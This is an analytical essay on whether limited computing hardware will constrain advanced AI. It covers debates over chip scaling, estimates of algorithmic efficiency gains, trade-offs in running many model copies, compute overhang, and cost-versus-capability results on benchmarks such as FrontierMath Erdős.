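Even if larger models would be generally intelligent, hardware might not allow anyone to build them. Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that this limit is close. His objection is about cost, and he accepts that scaling laws hold and that larger models will be better.

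His first premise is that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. This is consistent with the Chinchilla law, under which a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level lowers the loss by 0.053, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.035. He argues that for years better graphics chips supplied much of the growth, which kept the cost of each improvement manageable. His second premise is that the chips will no longer improve much. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but moving data between memory and the processor has improved more slowly. He thinks performance for the price reached its natural peak in about 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers could add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers.

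Dally's account of Nvidia's progress supports part of this, since the reduction from 32 bits per number to 4 cannot happen again. Dettmers concludes that exponential growth will now require exponential spending. In December 2025, he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. His argument does not fully support the title of his essay, partly because his definition of AGI requires physical as well as mental work. A system that could replace every office worker but did no physical work would not meet it.

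Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the computing company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and chips that run finished models often use less than 10%. Fu also argues that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips.

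Raising a training run from 20% of peak speed to 100% would get five times as much computation from the same chips. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones could roughly double that, for a total gain of about tenfold, the order of magnitude claimed in Together AI's summary. In practice, no program reaches 100%, because arithmetic units sit idle during the delays in moving data that Dettmers describes. These gains can also be made only once. Fu makes a good case that developers can still get more from existing hardware, but he does not show that chips will keep improving as they did.

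In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, the two also discussed smaller specialised models and designs other than the transformer. Both would change the method as well as its scale.

Hardware seems unlikely to be the first limit, given the money available. Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million. A run 54 times as large, enough to use the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text once, would cost about $27 billion with the same chips and efficiency, or under $3 billion if Fu's tenfold gain proved possible. Barak guessed that nobody would build a system that cost more than $100 billion to train. Both figures are well below that, so developers could probably afford to train on all the text even if Dettmers is right about the chips. Another 54-fold increase would cost nearly $1.5 trillion without better hardware or algorithms.

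## How far better algorithms can replace computation

Developers would not need another 54-fold increase in training compute if a better algorithm could get the same result from the chips they already have. Better algorithms have already saved a great deal of computation. It is less clear whether they save as much on a small computer as on a large one, and whether they can take a system beyond what larger computers have already achieved.

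### Measuring what an algorithm saves

Suppose an old training algorithm needs C FLOP to reach a certain level of performance, and a new one needs only C/f(C) FLOP to reach the same level. The factor f(C) is called the compute-equivalent gain. If it is 4, the new algorithm needs a quarter of the compute. "Algorithm" here covers the design of the network and all the choices about how to train it.

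Earlier studies usually gave the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of C because a new algorithm may save more at one scale than at another. Here are two imaginary algorithms, one with a constant gain and one with a scale-dependent gain, which grows with C:

| Compute the old algorithm uses | Needed by a new algorithm with a constant gain | Needed by a new algorithm with a growing gain |
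|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP (4-fold gain) | 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP (4-fold gain) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP (4-fold gain) | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP (400-fold gain) |

A researcher who could afford only the smaller experiment would see no difference between the two algorithms.

Forecasters often combine hardware and software into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. With the constant gain, a training run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the old algorithm would need that much to match it. The growing gain in the table rises with the cube root of C. If that pattern continued to 10^24 FLOP, the gain would be 8,000, and the old algorithm would need 8 × 10^27 FLOP to match the same run. The formula Capability = Compute × Algorithms therefore works only when the gain is constant. When the gain grows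 with compute, forecasters have to specify the amount of compute to say how good an algorithm is.

### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

Gundlach and colleagues cite two well-known estimates of past progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to classify pictures as well as AlexNet did fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold per year. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold per year.

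A 22,000-fold gain is hard to explain by listing inventions. The best-known improvements to language models each save a factor of about two, and reaching 22,000 would take more than 14 independent doublings. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by Ho, raises the same problem for his more recent guess of about tenfold per year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

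### What happens when researchers remove the improvements

To find the source of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

Most of the gains were under twofold. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave a 1.44-fold gain over the original. Rescaling the signals before each layer's computation instead of after gave a 1.87-fold gain. AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain over the simpler method it replaced. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

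The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The group compared its modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of network that language researchers commonly used before 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes that researchers made to the transformer after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

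The group attributes this to components working best with others from the same period. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Multiplying the savings reported in separate papers is likely to overstate the total savings for the same reason.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

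These experiments account for very little of the 22,000-fold gain, but they were all small. The group therefore trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model could remove. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter target of 2.5.

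The fitted curves show why. The removable loss falls in proportion to C^-0.067 for the LSTM and C^-0.093 for the transformer. Tightening the target from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore multiplies the compute each one needs by

- (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1/0.067) ≈ 98 for the LSTM
- (3.4 ÷ 2.5)^(1/0.093) ≈ 27 for the transformer.

The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 98 ÷ 27, or about 3.6, from 7.9 to nearly 29. A small difference in the exponents becomes a very large difference in compute if the curves continue. At the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. The later changes to the transformer hardly affected the exponent, since a version without them had an exponent of 0.089.

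The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed their advice would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer would increase both by about the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching, which gives about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 7 at 10^23 FLOP. These figures are approximate because they rely on DeepMind's original constants, which other researchers later corrected.

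To estimate the total gain by 2023, the group extended its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level of compute that its trend for notable models gives for that year:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

An LSTM would therefore have needed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match such a model, twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300-fold. Because gains multiply, the group compared their logarithms. On that scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

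On a small computer, most of this progress disappears. With 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement the group estimates for a decade of Moore's law.

### How much to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the rule C = 6ND. The 2023 estimate extrapolates to a run about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP kept the same, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so that conclusion is more certain than the figure of 3,360.

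The LSTM may also look worse than it is because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published little on how to scale up LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The group didn't test improvements in training data, and the study stops at 2023, before developers began to train models to reason. Ho's figure of 22,000 is also 6.5 times the group's total. Better data or many small inventions might explain the difference, or the extrapolation might be wrong.

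The study may underestimate how much depends on scale. Part of the 2.6 for "everything else" is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The study treats this gain as constant, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which it kept growing with compute. One estimated the gain at about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP.

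Scale-dependent gains also make yearly rates of progress misleading. Suppose developers invent nothing new and keep training the same mixture-of-experts design with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would improve by about 63% a year, entirely because the training runs get larger. It would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

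### Cheap ideas with expensive benefits

Two other studies seem to show that compute matters much less for algorithmic progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate compute-independent changes, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which mainly help at large scales. They tested examples of both on copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient:

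| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescaling signals) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encoding word positions) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The best result was a roughly 3.5-fold gain from combining three compute-independent changes in the smaller model. One of them, FlashAttention, does the same calculation while moving less data. By itself it saved almost no FLOP, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, so comparing FLOP alone misses most of its benefit.

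The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues show that some changes help at both sizes, but not that they would help as much at the size of GPT-4.

Sparse attention processes each token using only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when the finished model runs. Both changes made the small model worse but did better in the larger one, which fits the idea of a scale-dependent gain. However, the reported numbers don't quite agree with each other. In the larger model, both changes had lower error than the unchanged version, so by the study's definition their gains should have been at least 1.

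In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in the design and pre-training of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody could use more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

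This is compatible with the finding that most progress depended on scale, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the idea saves once people use it. The transformer took little compute to find, and it saves far more in large training runs than in small ones. By Barnett's estimate, all the models trained for the paper that introduced it used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Each was trained on one machine with eight chips from 2016. The design gives a gain of several hundredfold only in training runs hundreds of times larger than all those experiments combined.

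The Chinchilla law took more compute to find, since DeepMind trained hundreds of models, some of them large. Later researchers traced the mistake in the earlier scaling law partly to the small models Kaplan's team had used. So although some scale-dependent ideas can be found with little compute, others are easy to miss without large experiments.

Barnett's count omits much of the work, including failed experiments and later checks that an idea still helps in a large model. These checks are important because small tests can mislead in both directions. Sparse attention would have looked like a failure to anyone who tested it only on the smaller model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

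The count also gives all 36 innovations equal weight, so half of them could provide far more or far less than half the benefit. Among the innovations that needed significant computation, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 10^24 FLOP.

### Better data

Developers can also improve the text a model learns from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

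Multiplying these gives 44, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold per year, or 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

The gain from better data may not carry over to the largest models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from filtered text, whereas a large model can make use of almost everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less and less as compute increased, until it was better not to filter at all. Filtering also leaves less text to train on, and developers may soon run short of it.

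Patel and Han also doubt that FLOP saved is the right measure of the recipes' contribution. When developers enlarge a model, memory can run out, and the updates to its parameters can become so large that training fails. Much of the work on recipes went into preventing such problems. A small experiment does not measure the value of that work because the problems never arise there. If this is right, better algorithms often let developers use more compute as well as save it.

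### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

Recent estimates of how much less compute developers need each year range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold, largely because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
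| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Models of different abilities, adjusted for their training compute | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | The cheapest models to reach a level that others had already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

The sixfold estimate comes from Epoch AI, which first put many benchmarks on one scale of capability. It assumed that

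capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithm. The increase in b over time, converted into compute, gives the rate of progress.

The result depends heavily on k, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Suppose b rises by 7.8 points a year. If k is 10, a year of better algorithms is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.78, or about 6. If k is only 5, it is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^1.56, or about 36. Epoch estimated k from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, which explains much of the wide range.

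Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a simpler method. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across scores was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold.

In one of his examples, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The newer model did better on benchmarks and used about a tenth of the training compute.

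Scher's method measures catching up, which is often easier than reaching a level for the first time. The later developer knows that the goal is possible and may know roughly how someone achieved it. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. A 33-fold saving of this kind reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it does not let anyone reach a new level with 33 times less compute.

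Epoch tried to exclude distilled models from its main estimate, although companies often don't reveal which models are distilled. Scher included them because people who want to catch up will use whatever models already exist. Both choices are reasonable because the estimates answer different questions.

Scher's higher figure is less reliable than his lower one. His rates for individual scores run from twofold to 30,000-fold per year. The highest is for a score that Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When he left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the rate would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

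Some of the remaining progress may not be algorithmic. Newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include.

The threefold estimate may also be unreliable, because Ho's statistical model assumed that every company had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also had the best methods, the model could attribute gains from compute to methods, or the reverse. Epoch AI reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

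In the newsletter, Ho guesses that the rate is about tenfold per year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. A gain of several-fold per year seems likely for abilities that models already have. There is much less evidence about how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

### Where compute and algorithms need each other

Better algorithms replace computation most reliably at levels of performance that someone has already reached. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls threefold a year, a system that first took 10^27 FLOP to train would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after five years. At Scher's 20-fold rate, it would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year.

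If progress at the frontier were just as fast, better algorithms could replace the second 54-fold increase in compute, which would otherwise cost nearly $1.5 trillion. This would take 2.2 years if algorithms improved sixfold a year, 3.6 years at threefold, and almost nine years at the 1.57-fold rate from small experiments. These estimates assume that algorithms would improve at the same rate while training runs stayed the same size. If most past gains came from using a few inventions at ever larger scales, the wait would be longer.

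Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale also affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. If algorithms improve steadily at every scale, a fixed limit allows more capable systems each year. Forethought argues that such a limit would remain effective for longer if most gains depend on scale, because developers below the limit would miss much of the benefit.

Predictions about larger computers are less certain for the same reason. More compute lets researchers test ideas that could not have worked before, so rapid invention might follow a large increase in hardware even if the hardware then stopped growing. Forethought concludes that scale-dependent gains could make future progress at fixed compute either slower or faster than past rates suggest. Past data cannot settle this, because the largest computers have never stayed the same size for long.

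How quickly an early system becomes cheaper to run also matters, because a more efficient training method does not necessarily produce a smaller model. In a separate study that Scher cites, Gundlach's group found that the price of running models at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they attributed about a threefold reduction a year to better algorithms. At that rate, a system that needed a hundred times too much hardware for some use would become practical in a little over four years.

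## How limited computation constrains what an early system can do

Until such savings arrive, the developer of an early system has a fixed number of chips, which can run a larger model, more copies of it, faster copies, or copies that think longer about each problem. More of one means less of the others. A shortage of compute may therefore leave the system able to do a task but slow at it, or leave too few copies for all the work that people want from it.

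### Size, copies, speed and thinking time

A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to produce one token. If a cluster performs F FLOP/s and runs n copies that each produce v tokens per second, then

n × v × 2N = F.

A problem that takes k tokens of thought keeps one copy busy for k/v seconds. Here are four ways to use an imaginary cluster that performs 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s:

| Choice | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per problem | Time per problem | Problems per hour |
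|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 trillion | 180,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 200 seconds | 3.2 million |
| Ten times the speed | 1.5 trillion | 18,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 20 seconds | 3.2 million |
| Ten times the size | 15 trillion | 18,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 200 seconds | 320,000 |
| A thousand times the thought | 1.5 trillion | 180,000 | 50 | 10 million | 2.3 days | 3,200 |

Using a larger model or letting it think longer reduces the number of problems the cluster can finish, so it is worth doing only where an attempt with less compute would probably fail.

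A system may also be able to do more kinds of work than it has the computing power to carry out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. In this model, raising the share of tasks that AI can do increases output only until it reaches 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or two thirds. If AI could do every task, researchers would still have to do some of them because the chips couldn't handle them all, and the company would still get the work of 1,500 people. More ability would add nothing until the company got more chips or used them more efficiently. The model assumes that people can also do every task, so it doesn't cover work that only an AI could do.

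### How many copies the training cluster can run

The cluster that trained a model is usually available to run it. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where D is the number of training tokens. If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T FLOP/s. Each copy needs 2Nv FLOP/s, so the number of copies is

(6ND/T) ÷ (2Nv) = 3D/(Tv).

The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model needs a larger training cluster as well as more compute for each copy. Suppose that D is 3 × 10^13 tokens, T is 10^7 seconds (about four months) and v is 50 tokens per second. The cluster can then run

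9 × 10^13 ÷ (10^7 × 50) = 180,000 copies.

All three inputs are assumptions. If each copy ran at nine tokens per second, Cannell's estimate for human thought, the calculation would give a million copies. The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. If they reach 20% of their peak speed when training but only 10% when running the model, roughly the figures Dan Fu gives, the original estimate falls to 90,000 copies.

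Limited memory can reduce the number of copies much further. Suppose the model has 1.5 trillion parameters, as in the table's first row, and is trained on a cluster of B200s, each running at 20% of its 8-bit peak of about 10^16 FLOP/s. The cluster then has about 13,500 chips and 2,600 terabytes of total memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights occupy 750 gigabytes. If each group of eight chips holds one set of weights, the weights fill about half the memory, which leaves each of the 180,000 copies about 7 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

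A copy that reads long documents or works for days may need much more memory. The cluster has room for about 19,000 copies at 70 gigabytes each, but only 1,300 at 1 terabyte each, the figure in Cannell's example of working memory. Long texts also add computation that the rule of 2N FLOP per token leaves out, since the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of each copy. A B200 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If it must do this for every token, each copy can produce at most about 42 tokens per second, slightly below the rate used in the calculation. At 500 tokens per second, each chip could read only 16 gigabytes per token, so the operator would have to spread one set of weights over at least 47 chips, which makes higher speeds harder to reach than the table suggests.

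A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for training and running by about the same factor, so the formula still gives 180,000 copies. But all the parameters have to stay in memory, even though the model uses only some of them for each token. If a tenth of the 1.5 trillion parameters were active at a time, the training cluster would need only a tenth as many chips, and each of the 180,000 copies would have about 0.7 gigabytes of working memory instead of 7. Such a cluster would probably run out of memory long before it used all its processing capacity.

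The developer also needs chips to train the next model. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to running models, and he thinks the share is now 50% or more. A developer that used half its cluster to run models could run half as many copies as it could with the whole cluster.

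### Compute overhang and the first system

Suppose one copy of a newly found algorithm A needs C(A, L, v) FLOP/s to run at performance level L and speed v. If the chips available for it perform H FLOP/s in total, they can run H/C(A, L, v) copies. A compute overhang exists when this number is already large when someone finds the algorithm. A large overhang would let the first human-level system run in great numbers almost at once. Without an overhang, the system would barely run on the largest cluster, and people would have time to adjust while it became cheaper to run.

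How much compute an early system needs affects the debate over whether to develop AI sooner or later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2023 that developing it sooner would probably make its impact more gradual, because there would be less unused computing power (an "overhang") for it to exploit. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that if one gaming graphics card can run a human-level mind, the overhang is already enormous and developing AI sooner can't prevent it.

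Byrnes also argues that a much better algorithm might first reach human level on a small cluster. Adapting it to a giant cluster would take a lot of engineering, and the algorithm's discoverers would have to persuade someone to pay for it.

If human-level AI is developed the way recent systems have been, the first such system will probably use a great deal of compute for each piece of work. Companies often reach a new level of ability first with a system that is very expensive to run, and cheaper ones follow. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at its highest setting on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, according to a figure cited in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

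A cluster that trains a language model for months on 30 trillion tokens should have much more computing power than it needs to run the model. It can produce 9 million tokens per second, or about 32 billion per hour. The whole cluster would do only one person's work if the model needed all 32 billion tokens to match an hour of that person's work. A person thinks the equivalent of about 32,000 tokens in an hour, at nine tokens per second. A first system could be that inefficient on a few very hard problems, but is unlikely to be on ordinary work.

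Even when there is an overhang, the chips may already be in use. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that half the providers the firm asked for 64 H100 or H200 chips were sold out, and that customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Someone with a better algorithm would have to outbid existing users or persuade a company with a large cluster to switch to it. Either could happen quickly if the algorithm were valuable enough, but other people would probably notice.

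### The ratio of training to running

The number of copies depends on how much more compute a system needs to learn than to work. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites Karnofsky's claim that the ratio might be "several hundred million" for future AI. The language model in the example falls in between, since its training takes as much compute as running one copy at 50 tokens per second for 57,000 years.

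Dividing this ratio by the length of training in years gives the number of copies the training cluster can run. Training in the example lasts 0.32 years, so the ratios give very different results:

| System | Training compute, in years of running one copy | Copies on the training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with the human ratio | 20 | about 60 |
| Language model in the example | 57,000 | 180,000 |
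| AI with a ratio of 300 million | 300 million | about 1 billion |

A system that learned as efficiently as a person could be trained on a very small cluster, so it would start with few copies. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. About 32 B200s could do this in four months at 20% of their 8-bit peak, if they had enough memory. The same 32 chips could run only about 60 copies, while the 13,500-chip cluster could run 27,000. The overhang in this case would be hardware that other people own.

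Nobody has fully explained why the human ratio is so low. One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that a brain of our size would learn best over a far longer life than anyone has. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the Chinchilla law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives an ideal of 2 × 10^15 tokens, or about 7 million years of experience at nine tokens per second. Early humans died long before that, so a brain that needed that much experience would have given them no evolutionary advantage.

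Byrnes thinks this may be partly right, but he doubts that the brain's memory is nearly as large as the explanation requires, and he sees little reason to expect the brain's learning methods to follow a law fitted to transformers. People also often stop improving at a skill after some years of practice, which would be surprising if the brain had received only a tiny part of the experience it could use. He thinks different algorithms have different ratios. If so, we can infer little about a system built on another method from the ratio for today's language models.

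### What more compute per problem can buy

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats a model's score on a test as a function of the money spent on running the model. An evaluator can report the score at which more spending stops helping, or the lowest spending that reaches a chosen score. If the model's score levels off below the chosen score, running the model with more compute will not reach it.

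Results in research mathematics show both the benefit and the limits of spending more on computation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures, nearly all posed or made popular by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult of 652 unsolved problems on a website he runs. Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

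A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The conjecture it proved concerns the sums of pairs of numbers in a set. As the set grows, the number of different primes that divide at least one of these sums must grow faster than the logarithm of the set's size. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68.

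Astra actually had more than $300 to spend on each problem. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the test program counted its tokens at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol and let failed attempts run to $545 or more. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a solution that had cost $405. They also made further attempts with Astra, most of them with larger budgets, and reached a total of five solved problems:

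| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much therefore led to two and a half times as many solved problems. Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so a strict spending limit would probably have made Astra look less capable than it was. Luck also played a part, because Astra solved two of the problems in only one attempt out of three.

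The other models did not fail problem 74 for lack of compute. Astra once solved it for $47, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed with $300, even though Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's. But Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems without solving any, so a budget of this size was not enough for it to solve those problems.

The other models never had the larger budgets, so the test doesn't show whether they would have solved something with more money. It may also understate the mathematical ability of all five. Lean's library lacks many standard results, and a model that needs one has to prove it from scratch. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

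After these failures, AI solved some of the remaining problems. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. In September, Epoch had complained that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more compute per problem.

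Extra computation also gives diminishing returns on more ordinary work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart that plots cost against time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. By Ord's reading, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times as much as a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long. A human engineer cost about $120 per hour whatever the length of the task.

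Ord warns that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were probably estimates and may be several times too high, so the comparison with human wages is uncertain. The shape of the curves is better evidence. Every AI model he examined eventually levelled off, after which using more tokens hardly increased the length of the tasks it could complete.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated from three benchmarks that the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold per year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold per year on graduate-level science questions and about twelvefold on competition mathematics. It also fell about fivefold on software problems,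 but that sample included so few models that the true trend could have been upward.

If prices fell five- to tenfold per year, a system that cost a hundred times too much for some job would become affordable in two to three years. With better algorithms alone, it would take a little over four. The price of the highest science scores fell 31-fold per year, but the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

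Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this cost can rise even as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result becomes ten times as expensive. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per run. The share was much smaller for the software and mathematics tests.

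The price of a completed job is harder to measure than the price of a token, because newer models often use more tokens per job. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price of a completed job over the 16 months up to July 2026 but could not determine whether it had risen or fallen. Its token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so it could not detect earlier changes in how many tokens models used per job.

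Ord and Epoch disagree about how serious these costs are. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer reasoning. A company trains a model once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for the reasoning every time someone uses the model. On this view, real applications will fall further behind what the best models can do in tests.

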